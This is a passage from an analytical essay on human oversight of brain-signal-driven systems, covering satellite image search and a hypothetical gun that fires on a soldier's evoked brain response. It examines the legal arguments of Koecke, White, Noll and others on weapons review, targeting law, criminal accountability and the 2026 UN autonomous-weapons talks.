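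Those who would let systems act without review can point out that people are slow and often wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The experiments in the previous section support him, since people who could overrule a more accurate machine usually made the results worse. In *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, Afina (2019) wants users to have an unconditional power to override such systems, but still asks how far anyone can trust the users' judgement.

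Whether review is worthwhile depends on how good the reviewer is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the worked example, three of the 15 flagged pictures are targets. If a reviewer judges 90% of targets and 90% of false alarms correctly, on average she wrongly rejects 0.3 targets and prevents 10.8 wrong actions. Ignoring delay, skipping her review would be better only if failing to act on one real target did more harm than 36 wrong actions.

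A poor reviewer would prevent far fewer wrong actions for each target lost. If she accepted 34% of the real targets and 20% of the false alarms, the rates at which people in *Beyond AI advice* accepted an AI's right and wrong answers, she would lose about two of the three targets and prevent 9.6 wrong actions. The ratio of wrong actions prevented to targets lost would fall from 36 to about five. This is an analogy, since the people in those experiments had already formed an opposing view, but it shows that the case for review depends on the quality of the review.

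Delay matters much less in image search than in driving. An analyst who spent four seconds on each picture could review all 15 in a minute, and a missile site will usually still be there. A driver who had to confirm that she wanted to brake would need at least as long to do that as to press the pedal, which would use up all 130 milliseconds. So the need for speed can justify acting on a signal the person has not reviewed in a car, but hardly ever in a search of satellite photographs.

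### Remedies

Confirmation prevents premature action if the person can see the picture, has time to examine it and can say no without penalty. It works better if she records her own judgement first, as the radiologists with the German safety net did. If she confirms hundreds of alarms an hour, she may start pressing the button by reflex.

Designers can have someone check a sample of the discarded images, but a random sample will probably miss any discarded targets when targets are rare. With four targets among 10,000 images, the example decoder would discard about 8,750, including one that contained a target. A random check of 200 discarded images would have about a 2% chance of finding it.

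Checking the pictures that scored just below the threshold is more efficient than checking discarded pictures at random. In the original example of 100 pictures, the missed target would be among the next 19, whereas a random 19 of the 85 discarded pictures would include it only 22% of the time. But this won't reliably find a target that the viewer missed because she was blinking, since its score could be anywhere below the threshold.

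Designers can detect such lapses by planting pictures of known targets in the stream. If they add 100 to the 10,000 pictures, the decoder should flag about 75. If it flags only 50, the viewer may be tired or her signal may have changed, and someone else should view that part of the stream again. Designers can use the planted targets to estimate how many real ones the system is missing, but not to locate them. The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult in a search for something nobody has seen before.

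Logs help to meet the tracing condition. A useful log would record how long each picture was on the screen, its score, the threshold and who chose it, and whether anyone opened the picture afterwards. Investigators could then tell whether an analyst rejected a target or never had the chance to examine it. If the log also kept the raw EEG, they could check the decoder, but Afina notes that brain recordings may capture a soldier's thoughts and emotions, so access to them would need strict limits.

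When there is no time for confirmation, designers can restrict the system to acts that someone can easily undo. A brain response could turn a camera towards a vehicle or put a picture at the top of a list, and the effect could lapse unless a person confirmed it within a set time. Correcting an error on the screen doesn't always undo its effects, because a patrol may already have stopped the wrong man by the time a police officer deletes a mistaken match.

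## The legal case of a weapon fired by a brain signal

No army is known to have a gun that fires when its operator's brain responds to a target. DARPA's image-search and threat-warning systems had no weapon attached. According to White's law-journal article *Brave New World* (2008), a US patent that DARPA and Duke University received in 2007 for a device that picks up brain signals lists "weapons or weapon systems" among its possible uses. But patents often list uses that nobody has firm plans for. Gielas (2025), on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, describes growing military investment in brain-computer interfaces in the United States and China, but doesn't identify a weapon that fires on an evoked response. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the legal implications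 theoretical for now.

Lawyers study the weapon anyway, because states are supposed to check whether a weapon is legal before they adopt it. Koecke, who wrote the most detailed analysis, acknowledges that such weapons may never exist.

### The gun and its operator

Koecke considers a hypothetical vehicle with a machine gun and an all-round camera, which a soldier operates remotely through a brain implant. With an active interface (Mode A), he turns the camera, chooses a target and fires by imagining a button press. With a reactive interface (Mode B), he looks for lawful targets as pictures of the vehicle's surroundings flash past him. The gun fires as soon as the computer detects his brain's response to a target, about 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees it. He can leave the system at any time, but he doesn't decide on individual shots.

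An implant records a clearer signal than electrodes on the scalp, so this weapon might make fewer decoding errors than the EEG systems in earlier sections, but it still can't decode a judgement that the soldier hasn't made.

Koecke starts from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, which obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. She argues that the review must cover the soldier as well as the gun. The soldier is part of the weapon system because the gun can't fire without his brain, though he isn't himself a weapon, because he can still think and stop. An enemy could fire a captured rifle but could not use this vehicle without its operator. She therefore treats the soldier, implant, computer, vehicle and gun together as one means of warfare, although the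 soldier keeps his legal status as a combatant.

The rifle comparison is not very convincing, because a rifle with a fingerprint lock also fires only for its owner, and nobody would call the owner part of the rifle. But her conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison. Reviewers would have to examine the decoder anyway, and they can't assess it without asking how soldiers respond to the pictures. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, suggest looking at what an interface does. One that only monitors a soldier's health would need no weapons review, but one that speeds up the choice of targets might. By that test, even a threat-warning system without a gun might need a review if soldiers used its alerts to decide whom to shoot.

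The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Koecke considers the duty to review weapons arguably part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The US Army has had a regulation on such reviews since at least 1979. On enforcement, White quotes Howard Levie, a scholar of the law of war, who doubted that Article 36 was more than a "pious wish" because states develop weapons so secretly.

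An implant also complicates surrender. The law protects soldiers who have given up fighting. A soldier can put down a rifle or take off an EEG cap, but he can't remove an implant, and his captors can't see whether it is still working. Lubell and Al-Khateeb fear that enemies might stop accepting surrenders from anyone they suspect of having one. They recommend an off switch and a way for captors to verify that the device is inactive.

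### Distinction and proportionality

Koecke tests both modes against two rules of targeting. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objects, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, so seeing that someone has a gun is not enough to justify an attack. Koecke borrows an example from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just killed a wolf that took one of his goats. In Mode A, the soldier can wait and watch what the man does next, whereas in Mode B the soldier's first response to the man could fire the weapon.

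People who must decide quickly make errors even in the simpler task of telling armed people from unarmed ones. Koecke cites a 2017 US Army Research Laboratory study in which participants viewed a rapid stream of images and had to engage only the people carrying guns. The median error rate was between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up.

Suppose the vehicle's camera shows 200 people, ten of them armed, and the error rate is 5% for both groups. The gun would fire at nine or ten armed people and nine or ten unarmed ones. At a 12% error rate, it would fire at about nine armed people and 23 unarmed ones. The man with the goats would count as a correct hit in both cases because he was carrying a rifle.

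Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, so the soldier has to estimate and weigh both. A fighter in an empty field might evoke much the same P300 as the same fighter beside a school bus, unless the soldier had learned to tell the two situations apart at a glance.

In Koecke's view, neither rule is a problem for Mode A, because the soldier decides on each shot as he would with any other remotely controlled gun.

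### Why testing would not be enough

An army could try to show in advance that Mode B complies with the law. In a simulator, a soldier's brain responses would select targets, and he would later review each target without time pressure. If his considered judgement nearly always matched his first response, the army could argue that it could predict lawful results and that he needed no control over individual shots.

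Koecke rejects this because tests can't rule out situations in which the soldier, given time, would have decided differently. The protocol also requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions, and she argues that these duties continue after a weapon has passed its tests. Letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious precaution that is available.

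An army might reply that it needs the speed of Mode B. Koecke answers that if Mode B is unlawful, neither side may use it, so neither is at a disadvantage. Koecke adds that an army that speeds up the fighting by using Mode B can't then cite the pace of the fighting as its reason for using it. The first answer assumes that the enemy obeys the law, but an army must still protect civilians even if its enemy breaks these rules.

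She concludes that the soldier must be "on the loop", which means that he supervises the weapon and can intervene. To spell this out, she uses a model by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik with three requirements:

- **Awareness.** The soldier understands the mission, the system and the situations in which his own responses go wrong.
- **Choice of when to use the weapon.** He can judge whether it suits the circumstances and leave it switched off if it does not.
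- **Control during the operation.** He can adjust the weapon's settings, supervise an attack and abort it.

Training and testing could give a Mode B operator the awareness he needs, and he can always switch the system off. But he can't abort a shot, because the gun fires on the earliest sign of his response. Koecke argues that the operator therefore can't make sure that his intention to obey the law governs what the gun does. Mode B would then violate distinction and proportionality in normal use, so armies could not lawfully adopt it.

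She admits that other lawyers may dispute the last step by arguing that the duty to take precautions applies only to particular attacks, not to the review of a weapon. On that view, an army could lawfully buy a Mode B system but would have to be very careful about where to use it.

### How well the argument holds

A central premise is that a reactive system can never comply with the law better than the same soldier deciding consciously. Koecke presents this as a matter of logic, but it is an empirical claim and could be false. If a fighter is visible for only half a second between two buildings, more time to think gives the soldier no more information, and he might abandon a correct first impression. Sajda and colleagues had a similar worry about viewers over-analysing an image. A soldier who has watched a screen for hours may also deliberate badly, or search so slowly that he overlooks civilians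 he would have seen in a quick pass through the pictures.

But fatigue may spoil quick responses too, and decoding adds errors that a button press does not. The premise is therefore probably true of today's decoders. An army could test this by having the same soldiers judge the same scenes both ways, at the start and end of a shift, and comparing how often each method selected a civilian.

The premise also concerns a soldier whose brain signal alone determines whether the gun fires. If the gun fired only when a vision program also identified a target, the two together might hit fewer civilians than the soldier would by deciding alone. Koecke accepts that someone could argue that a fully autonomous weapon would outperform people, so she could hardly dismiss this possibility. But she could reply that the army should then combine the vision program with the soldier's conscious decision. That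 reply works unless his conscious decision is worse than his first response.

Koecke also assumes that the brain responds before the soldier is aware of the target, and faster than any computer could. Both assumptions are doubtful, but correcting them does little to strengthen the case for Mode B. A soldier who has noticed a man with a rifle has still not decided to shoot him, and would have little or no time to stop the gun. An army that needs extreme speed could use an object detector instead of a brain signal, which makes speed an even weaker justification for Mode B.

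Soldiers' trained reactions are a more serious challenge. A soldier clearing a building may fire within a second of seeing an armed man, yet nobody concludes that this makes his rifle unlawful. Koecke concedes that soldiers in the heat of combat don't ponder their decisions.

The rifleman has to begin an action to fire. He can see an armed man and hold his fire, and he can often stop a movement he has started to prepare. In Mode B, by contrast, recognising a target and firing at it are the same event. This difference shrinks as training makes the rifleman's reaction more automatic. For a thoroughly drilled reaction, the law has to rely largely on how the army trained the soldier and where his commander sent him. Koecke considers these forms of prior control insufficient for Mode B.

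The power to abort also needs a more careful definition. No soldier can call back a bullet, and many missiles can't be diverted once launched, so the requirement must be that someone can still decide against the attack before the weapon fires. Some naval weapons don't meet even this requirement. A ship's crew can switch on a defensive gun that then shoots at incoming missiles by itself, which is easier to accept because civilians are unlikely to be in the line of fire. A Mode B system that shot only at drones over open water might satisfy distinction for the same reason. Koecke's verdict concerns an armed vehicle in normal use on land, and she says she has not set an absolute level of control for all weapons.

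Adding conscious confirmation would answer her objection, because the soldier could refuse each attack. But telling a fighter from a goatherd could take minutes, so the army would lose the speed Mode B was built for. The brain response would then only help the soldier find targets.

A designer might try to keep some of the speed by using a countdown, so that the gun fires after two seconds unless the soldier cancels. The soldier would formally have the power to abort, but the system would treat inaction as consent. A soldier who was distracted, or still working out what he had seen, would kill someone by doing nothing.

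### Whether applying the law takes words

In *Weaponising neurotechnology*, Noll (2014) makes the more radical objection that the law of war assumes one human being does the thinking, and that this thinking is tied to language. Weapons that draw on neuroscience spread the thinking across people and machines and largely remove language from it. To apply the law to these weapons, a state would have to add such a fundamental review of decisions that the weapons would no longer save the time they were designed to save. Noll concludes that nobody can assess whether future uses of them would be lawful. According to Koecke, Noll also holds that judging proportionality requires an inner dialogue in which the soldier puts the reasons for and against an attack into words.

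Koecke replies that soldiers in combat don't apply the law this way either. She cites the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, which leaves a fairly broad margin of judgement and describes proportionality as above all a question of common sense and good faith. She accepts that a person might weigh harm against advantage subconsciously, but she objects to Mode B because the person could not guide, predict or veto the result.

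Her reply succeeds against the literal version of Noll's claim, because much ordinary combat would be unlawful if every shot required an inner dialogue. But the words can come before or after the shot. Before a patrol, officers can discuss what the soldiers may shoot at and how much risk to civilians they will accept. Afterwards, an investigator can ask a soldier why he fired. Mode B still allows the earlier discussion, but the soldier could not give his reasons for firing, because he never decided to fire. He could only describe what he thinks he noticed.

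Noll and Koecke largely agree on the practical choice. The weapon would lose its speed with either a review thorough enough to satisfy Noll or the confirmation step that answers Koecke's objection.

### Who would answer for a wrongful death

White considered the case of a pilot who kills a civilian with an armed drone controlled through a brain interface. Unlike Koecke, he thought international law probably did not prohibit such weapons in themselves, provided that pilots could control them accurately. He expected they might even be more precise than existing drones. But he worried that nobody might be punishable when one killed the wrong person.

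To convict the pilot of the war crime of wilful killing, a prosecutor would have to prove a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. White sees problems with both. If the weapon fires when the pilot's brain recognises something, before he has worked out whether it is a combatant, he may not have performed a conscious act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, does not define the required act, because its drafters could not agree on how to treat failures to act. Judges cannot convict someone of conduct that was not already a crime, so this uncertainty would favour the pilot.

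White's analysis of the pilot's state of mind relies on experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. Libet found that people became aware of deciding to move about 200 milliseconds before they moved, but that brain activity had begun about 350 milliseconds before that awareness. He believed that people could still consciously veto the movement in the remaining time. A weapon that fired on the early activity would remove this veto, so the pilot might not have intended the killing or been able to prevent it. White notes that scholars dispute what Libet's results mean. The results also concern movements that people start themselves, so they apply better to a weapon that predicts a trigger pull than to one that reads a P300.

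A prosecutor could avoid much of this difficulty by pointing to the pilot's earlier choice to switch the weapon on above a crowded street, perhaps knowing how often it fired by mistake. Courts already reason this way about drivers. In 1956, New York's highest court held that the state could prosecute a man who had a seizure at the wheel and killed four children, because he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures.

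Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent under this approach, but it is unclear whether recklessness would be enough. White reports that recent international tribunals had accepted recklessness for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. However, the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise, and White was unsure which standard the International Criminal Court would apply.

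Investigators would also have to establish what went wrong. Gielas points out that the decoder makes this harder, because a death could result from the soldier's intention, a faulty device or a misreading of his brain activity. She suggests that recordings of stress and mental workload could help separate accidents from misconduct, although they would intrude on soldiers' privacy. White thinks an accused soldier could probably withhold this data under his right not to incriminate himself. The recordings might also be inconclusive, since a soldier could be highly stressed whether he committed murder or made an honest mistake.

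White proposes widening command responsibility. Under existing doctrine, a superior is criminally liable if he knew, or had information that should have made him suspect, that his subordinates were committing or about to commit war crimes, and he failed to take appropriate measures. White would extend liability to the officers who approve a weapon that creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes, and to its developers. Both groups are more likely than the pilot to know the weapon's error rate. He argues that without this change, states would have an incentive to build weapons that let them escape punishment for serious crimes.

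The incentive is a good reason for reform, but the legal basis for prosecuting developers is weaker. White cites as a precedent the conviction after the Second World War of the men who supplied Zyklon B, the poison used in Nazi gas chambers. Those men knew that their customers were using it to murder people, which is very different from an engineer knowing that a decoder sometimes makes mistakes.

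Command responsibility also normally depends on a crime by a subordinate. If the pilot committed no crime because he did not act voluntarily, there was no crime for his commander to prevent. White's proposal therefore amounts to a new offence of approving a dangerous weapon without adequate care. States would probably have to create it by agreement, since the Rome Statute does not let judges extend crimes by analogy.

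Noll doubts that the doctrine's basic categories would still apply, because these weapons make it hard to tell superior from subordinate. In a machine-first version of Mode B, a program would choose the pictures, the soldier's brain would respond to one, and an engineer would have set the threshold for firing. None of them would have ordered the shot. Yet the officer who sent the vehicle out would still command its operator and could withdraw the vehicle. So Noll's doubt applies more to who decided to kill a particular person than to who was in charge.

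Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe a more distant possibility that fits Noll's argument better. If commanders could stimulate a soldier's brain remotely, this might be equivalent to giving him an order, and he might be less to blame because he had less control. Lubell and Al-Khateeb also expect live brain data to increase commanders' responsibility, because a commander can be liable for some war crimes that he should have known about. An officer who could see that a Mode B operator was exhausted but left the gun switched on would find it hard to plead ignorance.

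### Where states stand

The main US policy on human control of weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not mention brain-computer interfaces.

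How the directive would apply to Mode B depends on whether a brain response counts as selecting a target. If it does, the weapon is semi-autonomous and could avoid the extra approval by senior officials that many autonomous weapons need. Otherwise, the weapon is autonomous. The word "judgment" suggests that an evoked response should not be enough, but "appropriate" gives the department wide discretion.

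Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although a month earlier 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

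The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed binding commitments. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal treaty negotiations also failed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

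The reported outcome does not mention brain-computer interfaces, and it is unclear whether the future instrument would cover Mode B. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines the weapons under discussion as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention. A government could argue that Mode B falls outside this definition because a soldier's brain takes part in every selection.

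Lubell and Al-Khateeb anticipate this kind of argument, warning that an interface could technically keep a person in the loop while leaving him to carry out what a computer has already determined. Their example is an interface that sends a computer's findings into the brain, but the same concern applies when a computer chooses what a soldier sees and acts on his response before he can object. The experts could address this concern by stating that a response the person has had no chance to review does not count as human intervention.

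Gielas also raises the option of prohibiting brain interfaces from directly controlling weapons while leaving medical uses alone. The same convention's members did something similar in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people but not military lasers in general. A ban on direct brain control of weapons would go further than Koecke's argument supports, because it would also outlaw Mode A. But it would be easier to enforce, since inspectors would not have to work out whether a gun fired on a soldier's command or on a response he never chose to give.
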